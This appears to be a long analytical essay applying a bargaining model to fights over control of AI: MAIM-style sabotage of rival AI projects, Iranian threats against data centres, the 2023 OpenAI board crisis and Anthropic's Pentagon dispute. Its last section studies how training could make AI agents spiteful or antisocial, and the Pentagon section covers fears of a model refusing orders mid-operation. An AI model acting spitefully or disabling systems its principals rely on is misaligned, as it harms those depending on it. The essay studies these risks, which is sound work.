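A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, even though the exchange would probably destroy it too. Under MAIM, a state sabotages its rival's AI project before it succeeds, and if all goes well both countries survive and the race only slows down. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this sabotage with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Even an actor with a d of −4 would want to sabotage a rival's bid if it expected little retaliation, because it prefers an open race to total loss. MAIM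 is then a warning in Schelling's sense, which is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear war.

But the target can retaliate against the attacker's data centres until neither side has a leading AI project. Either side can also attack suppliers they both depend on, such as the chip factories in Taiwan. These outcomes would destroy the prize without destroying the countries, so they might be far less bad than −4. A state with little AI of its own would hardly suffer from them. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country such as Russia might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

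At worst, sabotage could lead to a general war. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on an American data centre would probably be riskier than a cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war, in which case their threat of sabotage would be empty.

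Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable trigger, an attack that everyone can see coming, a known attacker and near-certain retaliation. They find none of the seven clearly present in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A country leading in AI has a reason to hold back if it expects sabotage, even if it would never find out who did it. That is true, but a country that can't identify the saboteur doesn't know whose demands to meet, and it may retaliate against the wrong country.

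### How much danger the threat needs

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, three researchers at RAND, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their argument that a state would lose essentially as much by halting its AI programme as by suffering an attack, since the programme is gone either way. If so, the state has little reason to halt.

Suppose B is about to bid for full control, and A can sabotage the bid with a 60% chance of success. If B holds back, the race continues and each side can expect half of control. If B bids and the sabotage succeeds, the race continues with B weakened and expecting only 0.4. If the sabotage fails, B gets everything. Bidding is then worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 to B, so B goes ahead even if A is certain to attack. Sabotage alone would deter B only if it worked more than 83% of the time. In the RAND argument, successful sabotage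 leaves B with 0.5, the same as holding back, so B has nothing to lose by bidding even if the sabotage is certain to succeed.

Sabotage may well fall short of 83%. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that developers who notice interference can go back to an earlier version of their model and continue. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting strategic effects, partly because attackers struggle to predict what their operations will do and to assemble enough experts. AI agents could ease the shortage of experts, but they could also help defenders.

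In the tabletop exercises that the MIRI essay describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them. These games are a small sample, but sabotage can delay a project without preventing its completion. For example, a project that needs a year of work and loses two months of progress every six months still finishes in 16 months.

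The threat can still deter B if sabotage might get out of hand. Let e be the probability that sabotage leads to mutual destruction, and suppose that A and B both have a d of −4. B holds back if

0.64(1 − e) − 4e < 0.5,

which means that e must be above 3%. If A does nothing, it loses everything, so it attacks as long as

0.36(1 − e) − 4e > 0,

which means that e must be below about 8%. (The 0.36 is a 60% chance of ending up with 0.6.) The threat therefore works only if the risk of escalation is between 3% and 8%. If the risk is lower, B makes its bid and A sabotages it. If it is higher, A doesn't dare to attack, and B can bid safely.

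Measures that make sabotage safer can therefore make it a weaker deterrent. The MIRI essay similarly argues, without the numbers, that if damaging the project only delays it, the attacker has to threaten something worse, such as attacks on assets outside AI, which makes deterrence much more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even against a rival determined to race. It slows the rival down, forces it to spend money on protection and may push it towards less risky research. If the rival carries on regardless, it reveals its intentions, and other states can then justify stronger measures. This may be true, but slowing a race achieves less than deterring one, and the stronger measures could start the war that MAIM aims to avoid.

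Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that many of the criticisms apply to any race for superintelligence, because frightened states would consider sabotage even if nobody had written a strategy for it. This is a fair point about the danger, but it doesn't settle whether advertising the strategy would help. The RAND researchers call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage would be self-defence. If governments disagree in the same way, both sides will feel justified, the attacker in its sabotage and the target in retaliating, which makes escalation more likely.

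### Recognising a bid for dominance

A also has to know when B is making its bid. AI research is being automated gradually, so B can approach a full recursion in steps too small to justify an attack. According to the MIRI essay, a model built to be a better programmer is probably also a better AI researcher, whatever its developers intended. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often find ways to improve it after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this through spies. Wildeford and Delaney add that advances in distributed computing or hidden data centres might let a project proceed in relative secrecy.

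The MIRI essay argues that using the threat of sabotage as leverage to demand inspections is circular, because A needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Outsiders could monitor these more easily, but everyone would have to give up or postpone some of the benefits of advanced AI.

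Rivals may also have too little time to act. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it taking months to years, which would leave rivals enough time.

They also deny that deterrence needs an exact trigger. American generals have suggested that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a collapse of the grid would be sudden and obvious, and no country comes close to causing one by accident, whereas an AI laboratory may approach a recursion through its ordinary work.

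In the model, this uncertainty could lead A to attack a harmless project. Suppose the risk of escalation is 5%, near the middle of the range in which the threat works. If B is making a bid, attacking is worth about 0.14 to A and doing nothing is worth 0. If B is not, attacking is worth about 0.33 and doing nothing is worth 0.5. A therefore does better to attack once it thinks a bid is at least 54% likely, even if there is a 46% chance that B's project is harmless.

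If the risk of escalation were below about 1.3%, A would gain by sabotaging B to get ahead in the race, even if it knew B was not making a bid. This resembles the routine sabotage in the tabletop exercises. Such sabotage would also undermine the deterrent, because B would have little reason to hold back if A was going to attack anyway.

### A target that prefers destruction to losing

So far the fear of war has restrained both sides. If B's d is 0.3, B has much less reason to fear escalation, which changes the range in which the threat works.

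| Attacker's d | Target's d | Risk of escalation at which the threat works |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4 | 3% to 8% |
| 0.3 | −4 | Above 3% |
| −4 | 0.3 | None |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Above 41% |

An attacker with a d of −4 cannot deter such a target, because B would hold back only if the risk of escalation were above 41%, and A will not attack if the risk is above 8%. If both sides have a d of 0.3, the threat works only when an attack would be extremely dangerous, and neither side would be afraid to let it become that dangerous.

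B would not necessarily respond to sabotage by destroying everything. An attack that leaves B with 0.4 is still better for B than mutual destruction, so B has a reason to rebuild. But if each successful attack lowers B's expected payoff by 0.1, B will be indifferent to destruction after the second and prefer it after the third. The attacker therefore has to limit the damage and convince B that it won't use the delay to seek control itself, since B would then face total loss. Inspections on both sides would do more to reassure B than a longer list of possible punishments.

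A target can act as if it prefers mutual destruction to losing even when it does not. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could commit in advance to massive retaliation, protect its data centres and hide the state of its research. If these measures raised the risk of escalation above 8%, a rival with a d of −4 would leave the project alone. They admit that the policy would be risky, but they do not think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreements about triggers and escalation. The policy would fail against a rival that preferred destruction to losing, and would lead to disaster if the rival had already committed to attacking.

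Domestic politics can also make a government less willing to settle. Wildeford and Delaney note that an American president who slowed AI development because of Chinese threats might seem to be giving in to blackmail. A president who feared this might refuse a deal that would be better for the country than a confrontation.

### Attacks and threats in the Gulf

States have begun to treat data centres as targets. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and in March Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026) reports that these were not AI data centres.

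In October, during a lull in the war, Iran extended the threat to AI. Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026), an Associated Press report, relays a warning from Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, that Iran would attack these targets if the war escalated sharply again. He also dismissed the latest American response as "insufficient". PressTV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026), an interview on Iranian state television, states the same condition in its title.

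Rezaei repeated the threat in a CNN interview that aired on 30 November. He said that if the United States restarted the war, Iran would "also target artificial intelligence data centers" this time, and American share prices would collapse. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) quotes him as predicting the "greatest economic crisis of the century". He meant sites in the Middle East, where American companies are investing heavily. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* (2026) reports that Microsoft promised in September to spend more than $10 billion on AI infrastructure in the region by 2030, and that several American companies are helping to build an AI campus in the Emirates. Iran's Revolutionary Guards have published a list of possible targets that includes cloud facilities belonging to Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and Oracle.

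Rezaei's threat is a form of deterrence, since he announced targets and offered to spare them if the United States did not attack. Spite is a poor explanation, because an actor that simply enjoyed harming Americans would have no reason to do either. The threat may also be ordinary coercion, since he made the October threat while complaining about an American response, and Iran wants the United States to lift a naval blockade. If the war resumed, deterrence would have failed, and revenge could then become a motive, as it probably was when Iraq burned Kuwait's oil wells.

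The threat also doesn't show that Iran prefers mutual destruction to losing, because Iran would not be wrecking anything it owned or hoped to control. The main harm to Iran would be further retaliation, and by then the United States would already be attacking it. This and the strikes in March make the threat fairly believable. Rezaei also told CNN that Iranians would never choose to surrender, which amounts to claiming a high d. But any government under blockade has reason to say that, whether or not it is true.

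The economic prediction is harder to believe. Destroying data centres in the Gulf would leave those in the United States running, though it could frighten investors. Rezaei may have emphasised the wealth of American families because data centres attract little sympathy. Landymore describes many social media posts jokingly begging Iran to bomb local data centres in the United States, and reports that voters had just backed all but one of 41 local ballot measures to restrict such centres.

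The governments that host the data centres have more to lose. According to *Global Times*, Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, told Al Jazeera that Rezaei was also addressing Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha, and wanted them to talk Washington out of another attack. These governments have presented themselves to investors as stable places in a troubled region, and even a few successful strikes would damage that reputation.

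It is too early to say whether the threat has worked. On 29 November, the day before the interview aired, President Trump told Axios that there should be no new attack on Iran until Israel had formed a stable government. The reason he gave was unrelated to data centres, though he may have had others.

The threats seem to be changing how countries build data centres. *Global Times* cites a Reuters report that the Emirates is considering several dispersed data centres instead of one large campus, along with air defences and underground protection. Hendrycks and his co-authors want rival superpowers to avoid this kind of fortification. The Emirates has good reason to protect itself against Iran, but the same defences would also make it harder for any other rival to sabotage or watch an AI project there.

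### The debate over striking Chinese data centres

In September 2026 several news outlets reported that Jacob Stokes, who served on the White House national security staff under President Obama, wanted the United States to consider bombing Chinese data centres. Stokes had written *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report published on 27 August by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks, would affect competition between the United States and China.

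The report's summary is more cautious than the headlines. It recommends an exercise in which officials would work out when and how they might act against a Chinese AGI project. It also recommends talks with China about AI, better tracking of progress towards AGI, and preparations to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. The full report discusses military strikes, including preventive strikes before China has AGI, but Stokes calls them the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French technology site Developpez.

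Stokes thinks covert action would be less dangerous. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) quotes his view that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, because states already treat them, to some extent, as normal behaviour short of war. This supports the lower steps of MAIM, but an attack that crippled a country's most important AI project would go well beyond what states are used to.

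At an online event a week after publication, Stokes urged the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to work out what intelligence they would need before taking such measures. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, replied that striking data centres over how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness" and could start a war between nuclear powers. In China, a video report by Kankan News (2026) presented the proposal as a sign of American anxiety.

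A rival can't easily tell planning an exercise from recommending an attack, even though an exercise might well convince officials that strikes would be a mistake. Chinese planners who read that American agencies are choosing targets have a reason to disperse their data centres, hide their progress and prepare to retaliate, and each of these would make a future crisis harder to control.

The CNAS report gives two reasons for restraint. AGI may emerge too gradually for a government to know when to strike. And AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. In the model, A attacked because it would otherwise lose all control. If A could still expect 0.3 of control after B's success, it would accept only about a 4% risk of escalation, half as much as before. Stealing the technology would also narrow China's lead, probably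 with much less risk of war, because it leaves the data centres standing.

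## Outside options in fights over control of AI companies

Employees can wreck an AI company without touching its data centres if enough of them walk out. Whether they do depends largely on their outside option, which is what they can fall back on if the bargain fails. A failed bargain usually hurts both sides in a war or a sabotage campaign, but people who leave a company as it falls apart may lose very little.

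### What a fallback does to a threat

Suppose A and B are fighting over a company that will collapse if they can't agree. Both are ordinary actors with a d of −4, so neither can credibly threaten to let that happen. Then another company offers A a job that would let it continue most of its work. Collapse followed by the new job is worth 0.6 to A on the common scale, so A now bargains exactly like an actor with a d of 0.6, although it feels no spite or fear and has no principled objection. Its threat to leave is a warning in Schelling's sense. The formula in the first section gives A half of (1 + 0.6 + 4), or 2.8, but only 1 is available, so A gets everything.

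B does better if it would also rather see the company collapse than lose control of it. If B's d is 0.3, it would refuse any deal that gave A more than 0.7 of control. A would then get 0.65 and B 0.35.

These results assume that the company collapses as soon as talks fail. If A and B could keep running it while they argued, A would leave only by choice, and B would have to offer just enough to stop A from leaving. Suppose they would otherwise split control evenly. A fallback worth 0.3 would then gain A nothing, because A could get 0.5 by staying. A fallback worth 0.6 would raise A's share only to 0.6. Game theorists call this the outside-option principle. A good fallback is therefore most valuable in a fast crisis, when neither side can wait.

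If both sides have a fallback worth 0.6, their minimum acceptable shares add up to 1.2, so no deal is possible, as with the deadlocked pair in the first section. But failing to agree is not disastrous here, because A and B each take their fallback and do better than under an even split.

A fallback is also easier to change than a motive. A third party can provide one overnight, as Microsoft did for OpenAI's staff in 2023, and a rival can try to undermine one, as Anthropic accused the Pentagon of doing in 2026.

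### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The board's duty was to make sure artificial general intelligence benefited humanity, whether or not investors profited. The chief executive, Sam Altman, sat on the board with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

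Many details of the crisis come from testimony in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit's mission. The jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The witnesses had reputations to protect, and some had a lot of money at stake.

On Friday 17 November 2023, the other four directors voted to fire Altman. They relied partly on a report in which Sutskever accused him of "a consistent pattern of lying", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), a local news site. Publicly, the board said only that he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned. They had not consulted Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, or heard Altman's side, according to the journalist Elizabeth Lopatto, who covered the trial.

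By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company that could employ people who left OpenAI, as Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. The directors looked for their own fallback and discussed merging with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI leaders, and making its chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI. Toner testified that she thought this was "an option worth considering", Lopatto reports. Sutskever recalled in a 2025 deposition that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were more open to it. He said it soon failed because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

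In a meeting after Altman's firing, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if he did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever remembered Toner replying, in effect, that it would be consistent with the mission.

On Sunday, talks about Altman's return broke down. The board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Mira Murati, the technology chief, who had been running OpenAI since Friday. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft.

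On Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow the two men unless the board reinstated them and resigned. The letter quoted Toner's remark as part of the case against the board. Murati and Sutskever both signed it. Sutskever testified that he changed sides to try to save the company from destruction (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

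Late on Tuesday, the board agreed to take Altman back. D'Angelo kept his seat, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up theirs. Bret Taylor, a software executive, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined the board.

### Why the board gave way

In her remark, Toner seems to claim a positive d out of principle. The claim was fairly believable because the independent directors owned no shares in OpenAI and so had little to lose personally if the company collapsed, but they conceded within days.

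The most likely explanation is that by Monday, OpenAI's collapse would no longer have destroyed what the board was trying to control. Altman would have led most of the same people at Microsoft, which already had a licence to use OpenAI's technology, and no nonprofit board would have had any say over them.

Suppose the board valued keeping the staff without Altman at 1, Altman's return with some conditions at 0.15, and his return on his own terms at 0. If the company's collapse would have ended its work, the board might have valued collapse at 0.3. Holding out would then have been better than accepting a conditional return, even if the staff were certain to leave. But if the same team would have continued its work at Microsoft, collapse was worse for the board than Altman's return on his own terms, say −0.2. If the staff would leave with probability t, holding out was then worth (1 − t) −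 0.2t, which is less than the 0.15 from a conditional return once t exceeds about 71%.

Microsoft's offer therefore weakened the board by making the staff more likely to leave and by making their departure worse for the board. Toner mentioned both effects in her testimony. She said the offer made the employees' threats much more credible and "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission, Luciano-Adams reports. Even if the directors had a positive d for a collapse that ended OpenAI's work, they could still have conceded, because they no longer had the power to cause such a collapse.

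The remark was also weaker than a threat, because someone can believe that closing the company might serve its mission without wanting to close it that week. Sutskever said he could imagine agreeing with Toner in extreme circumstances, but that at the time his answer was definitely no. One of the four people who had fired Altman therefore seems to have had a negative d all along.

The board had failed to secure the support of the people it depended on. Murati had supplied much of the evidence in Sutskever's report, and she later testified that Altman had not always been honest with her (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). But Toner complained that Murati was passive after the firing and never told her team that her conversations with the board had contributed to it. The staff had to choose between a leader they knew and a decision nobody would explain to them. Nadella testified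 that he could not get a straight answer either.

In return for the directors' concession, Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board at first, and OpenAI commissioned a law firm to investigate the firing. Nadella admitted that he had vetoed some board candidates and approved others, though Taylor testified that the outgoing directors technically made the appointments. The directors' gains did not last long. Altman regained his seat in March 2024, after the investigation, and by then most of the directors who had fired him were no longer on the board to object.

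### Would the staff have left?

Employees risked little by signing the letter, which said that they "may choose" to resign and so left them free to stay. Some later told reporters that few of them had wanted to work at Microsoft. Many also owned OpenAI shares and expected to sell some at a high price, but the shares would have lost most of their value if the staff had left. This gave them a strong reason to want Altman back, but also a reason not to carry out the threat if the board refused.

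The fallback also depended on Microsoft keeping an expensive promise. Nadella testified that Microsoft estimated the cost of bringing over Altman and his team at nearly $25 billion, American Bazaar reports. That is almost twice Microsoft's total investment of $13 billion in OpenAI. Nadella preferred to keep OpenAI intact and said that a mass departure would be very bad for both companies.

But Microsoft could not be sure that withdrawing the offer would keep OpenAI intact. If the staff left anyway, Microsoft could lose them to competitors. Courthouse News reports that Nadella wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. Microsoft therefore had a reason to honour the offer for at least the leaders and the most sought-after researchers, even if it might have been unwilling to hire everyone.

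Each employee's decision also depended on what the others did. Suppose a job at OpenAI is worth 1 to an employee if everyone stays, and its value falls steadily to 0 as everyone else leaves. If a job at Microsoft is worth 0.6, the employee should leave once more than 40% of the others are going. When about 91% of the staff had signed the letter, anyone who had planned to stay had good reason to reconsider, so the letter could make the departure more likely even though it bound nobody to leave.

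The threat was probably credible enough. The board only had to believe that so many of the 700 would leave that it would control very little. A firmer board might have waited to see who resigned. In the example above, waiting would have been reasonable if the board thought the chance of a mass departure was below 71%, but it would have had to judge this within hours, after the staff had rejected its authority and its chief scientist had changed sides.

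### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

In its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to give in to a much stronger party and accepted heavy losses, but it did not threaten to ruin anything.

Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still barred the military from using its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him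 until 27 February to accept such a term.

Hegseth backed this with two threats. He could label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut Claude out of military work, or he could use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the government require companies to fill its orders. Amodei refused on 26 February. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

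The Pentagon chose to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In March, Hegseth made the designation formal under two different laws, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. The government usually applies this label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

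### What each side feared

The Pentagon based its case on its dependence on Anthropic, and did not want a supplier to decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could change Claude's guardrails and the model itself. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a secret operation abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company had asked the contractor, Palantir, about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would "cause their software to stop working", but Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding.

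Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report in Defense News. Anthropic also told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch" in Claude.

Michael feared a kind of scorched earth, in which a supplier disables an asset the military has come to rely on. Anthropic's conduct is poor evidence that it intended this, since it stated its limits in advance and offered to help with its own replacement. An actor that preferred mutual ruin to losing would have had more leverage if it had kept the Pentagon dependent on it. But a military planner may worry about what a supplier can do as well as what it intends, because new management or a badly trained update could also make a model refuse orders in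 the middle of an operation.

Anthropic stood to lose far more than the contract. It says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation ahead of a planned public offering. The Pentagon stood to lose a model it was already using in classified work, and it had to pay to switch to other models.

### What a refusal reveals

Suppose that, on a scale where keeping the contract with both limits is worth 1 to Anthropic and giving up the limits is worth 0, losing only the contract is worth 0.6 because the company has plenty of other customers. Anthropic would then refuse to give up the limits, and the Pentagon could change Anthropic's mind only by making refusal worth less than 0. A label that the courts left in place might do that by lowering the value of refusal to −0.5. Anthropic would still refuse if it thought the courts were at least about 45% likely to lift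 the label, since the expected value of refusing at that probability is 0.45 × 0.6 − 0.55 × 0.5, or about 0.

The refusal therefore shows that Anthropic preferred a broken contract, with the penalties it expected, to giving up its limits. It is very little evidence of how Anthropic would rank an outcome that ruined both sides, because the Pentagon still had other suppliers and Anthropic still had other customers if the deal failed.

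The Defense Production Act would have applied a different kind of pressure by removing the option of leaving. An ordinary company would then obey, perhaps after losing in court, but one that preferred destruction to losing control might delete its model, or its engineers might refuse to work on a version without limits. Compulsion can therefore provoke the kind of resistance Michael feared from a supplier that would otherwise have left quietly.

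### Two laws, two courts

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because Congress had assigned cases under one of the laws to the appeals court in Washington. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked one designation and the wider bans, but in April the appeals court declined to suspend the other designation.

In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She struck down Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation before her. Weinger (2026) reports in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers but called the broader measures "illegal and baseless". She also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after designating it, which did not fit a real fear of sabotage.

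A week later, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The second designation was still in force, and the appeals court upheld it two to one on 25 September.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law covers any manipulation that could deny the military a product's function, even if the motive is noble. Bot Mutiny quotes him as writing that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The lack of a kill switch did not reassure him, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon will need new versions. He also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

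Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

In the bargaining model's terms, the majority let the Pentagon act on a supplier's power to disable its product without asking whether the supplier wanted to. That is prudent for a military that can't be sure of its suppliers' intentions. But almost every AI developer that updates its models has this power, so the test does little to distinguish dangerous suppliers from stubborn ones. It also gives suppliers a reason to hide their objections, because a company that states its limits openly risks a label that a quieter one might avoid.

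On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

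### Replacement, damage and time

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who bore the damage | A collapse would have hurt investors, customers and the nonprofit much more than staff with offers from Microsoft | Anthropic lost business, and the Pentagon had to replace a working model |
| Who could replace whom | The staff could replace their employer, but the board could not replace the staff | Each could replace the other at a cost |
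| What courts changed | Nothing during the crisis | They narrowed the penalty for refusing, but left Claude shut out of Pentagon work |

At OpenAI only one side had a good fallback, so that side won almost completely. Anthropic and the Pentagon both had good fallbacks, and they separated. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that, by September, the Pentagon's technology chief said 90% of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the rest was due to move by October.

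This makes the wider sanctions harder to explain as self-protection. The Pentagon could remove the risk to its own systems by changing suppliers, so it did not need to stop contractors from using Claude for unrelated work. One explanation is retaliation, as Lin found. Another is that the Pentagon wanted to show other AI companies that they would be punished for refusing. The two motives are hard to tell apart from the outside, since setting an example also requires a punishment that hurts.

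Courts limited what Anthropic lost by refusing, but they worked slowly. Lin's judgment protected the company's business with civilian agencies and its ordinary dealings with defence contractors, so refusing did less damage than Hegseth had intended. Neither court could restore the old relationship, and most of the classified work had already moved by the time of the September ruling. Judges can review directors who wreck a company to keep it from a buyer, but the contest at OpenAI ended before anyone could ask a court whether a nonprofit board could let its company collapse for the sake of its mission.

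The outcome in 2026 also depended on several companies having models good enough for the Pentagon's work. If one developer were far ahead, the government would have no comparable supplier and a much stronger reason to compel the developer to cooperate. The developer would have more leverage at first, but it could lose the right to walk away, which had allowed Anthropic to refuse without threatening anyone.

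## AI agents as bargainers, and surrogate goals

People and organisations can leave some of their bargaining to AI agents, and rivals then have to deal with the agent's preferences as well as its owner's. Suppose the owner is an ordinary actor with a d of −4, but the agent bargains as if its d were 0.6. The agent will get good terms from a rival that gives way easily. It will find no acceptable deal with a rival whose d is 0.5, because their minimum acceptable shares add up to 1.1, and its owner will suffer the −4. An AI system that pursues its own goals is a party to the contest, and d describes that system's preferences.

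*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) hypothesizes that people will be less willing to let a language model refuse a low offer in the ultimatum game on someone's behalf, because a machine's refusal lacks the social meaning of a person's. But if rivals know that an agent will accept anything, they will offer it very little, so its owner has a reason to prefer a more stubborn one.

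### How training might produce spite

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2023 report on spite describes four ways training could unintentionally make an AI system spiteful.

Spite could work as a commitment device. Suppose a developer trains agents by having them play Chicken against one another repeatedly. An agent that would rather crash than swerve makes the others swerve, so it earns high scores, and training reinforces that preference.

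Agents could also learn spite because it helps them earn reward. If a developer keeps only the agents that finish ahead of the rest, taking a point from a competitor helps an agent as much as gaining one. An agent that cared only about its lead would have an a of 1 in the formula for spite and would insist on at least half of any prize.

An agent that learns by imitating people may copy those who retaliate even when they gain nothing from it. Human negotiators also often overestimate how much their interests conflict with the other side's, and the agent may pick up this mistake.

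An agent may also generalize badly from its training. Suppose agents learn never to cooperate again with anyone who cheats. If this threat deters all cheating during training, no agent carries it out, so training does not correct its severity. After release, an agent may permanently refuse to cooperate in response to one small lapse.

The report's remedies follow from these mechanisms. Developers could score agents on their own results instead of their rank, replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and remove vengeful examples from the data that agents imitate. They could also search for situations that provoke spite and penalise it there. A useful agent sometimes has to punish cheating, so developers would need a good test to tell this from spite. It is unclear whether the effects of this early training would last in a system whose goals went wrong anyway.

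A less spiteful agent might get worse offers. According to the report, this effect is probably small, because rivals often can't see how spiteful an AI system is or have already committed. The same reasoning makes the commitment-device route less likely, since spite wins concessions only from rivals who notice it.

Later experiments are mostly relevant to imitation and faulty generalization. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, report that fine-tuning (extra training on a small set of examples) can produce human-like antisocial behaviour in language models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) finds that what a model reads about AI during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, affects how well-behaved it becomes. It also cites evidence that models tend to revert towards habits learned in pretraining when developers later try to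 change them.

*Social Priors* (2026) trained some models to expect the worst of their users and others to expect the best. In an economic game, the suspicious models expected less in return from people and sent them less, but they did not send less to a random device with the same record. They also lost most of their preference for helping the user over a third party. This looks more like distrust than spite, so it is closer to the fear that caused most of the destruction in the first-strike experiments on people.

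Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing for spite itself in *neuralFOMO*. They let eight models choose how many points to give themselves and another model. In one set of choices, a model could gain 5 points and give its peer 7, gain 4 and give the peer 1, gain 2 and make the peer lose 2, or lose 1 and make the peer lose 6. A model that maximizes only its own points picks the first option. Under the formula for spite, it should switch to the second once *a* exceeds about 0.17, to the third above 0.67 and to the last above 0.75.

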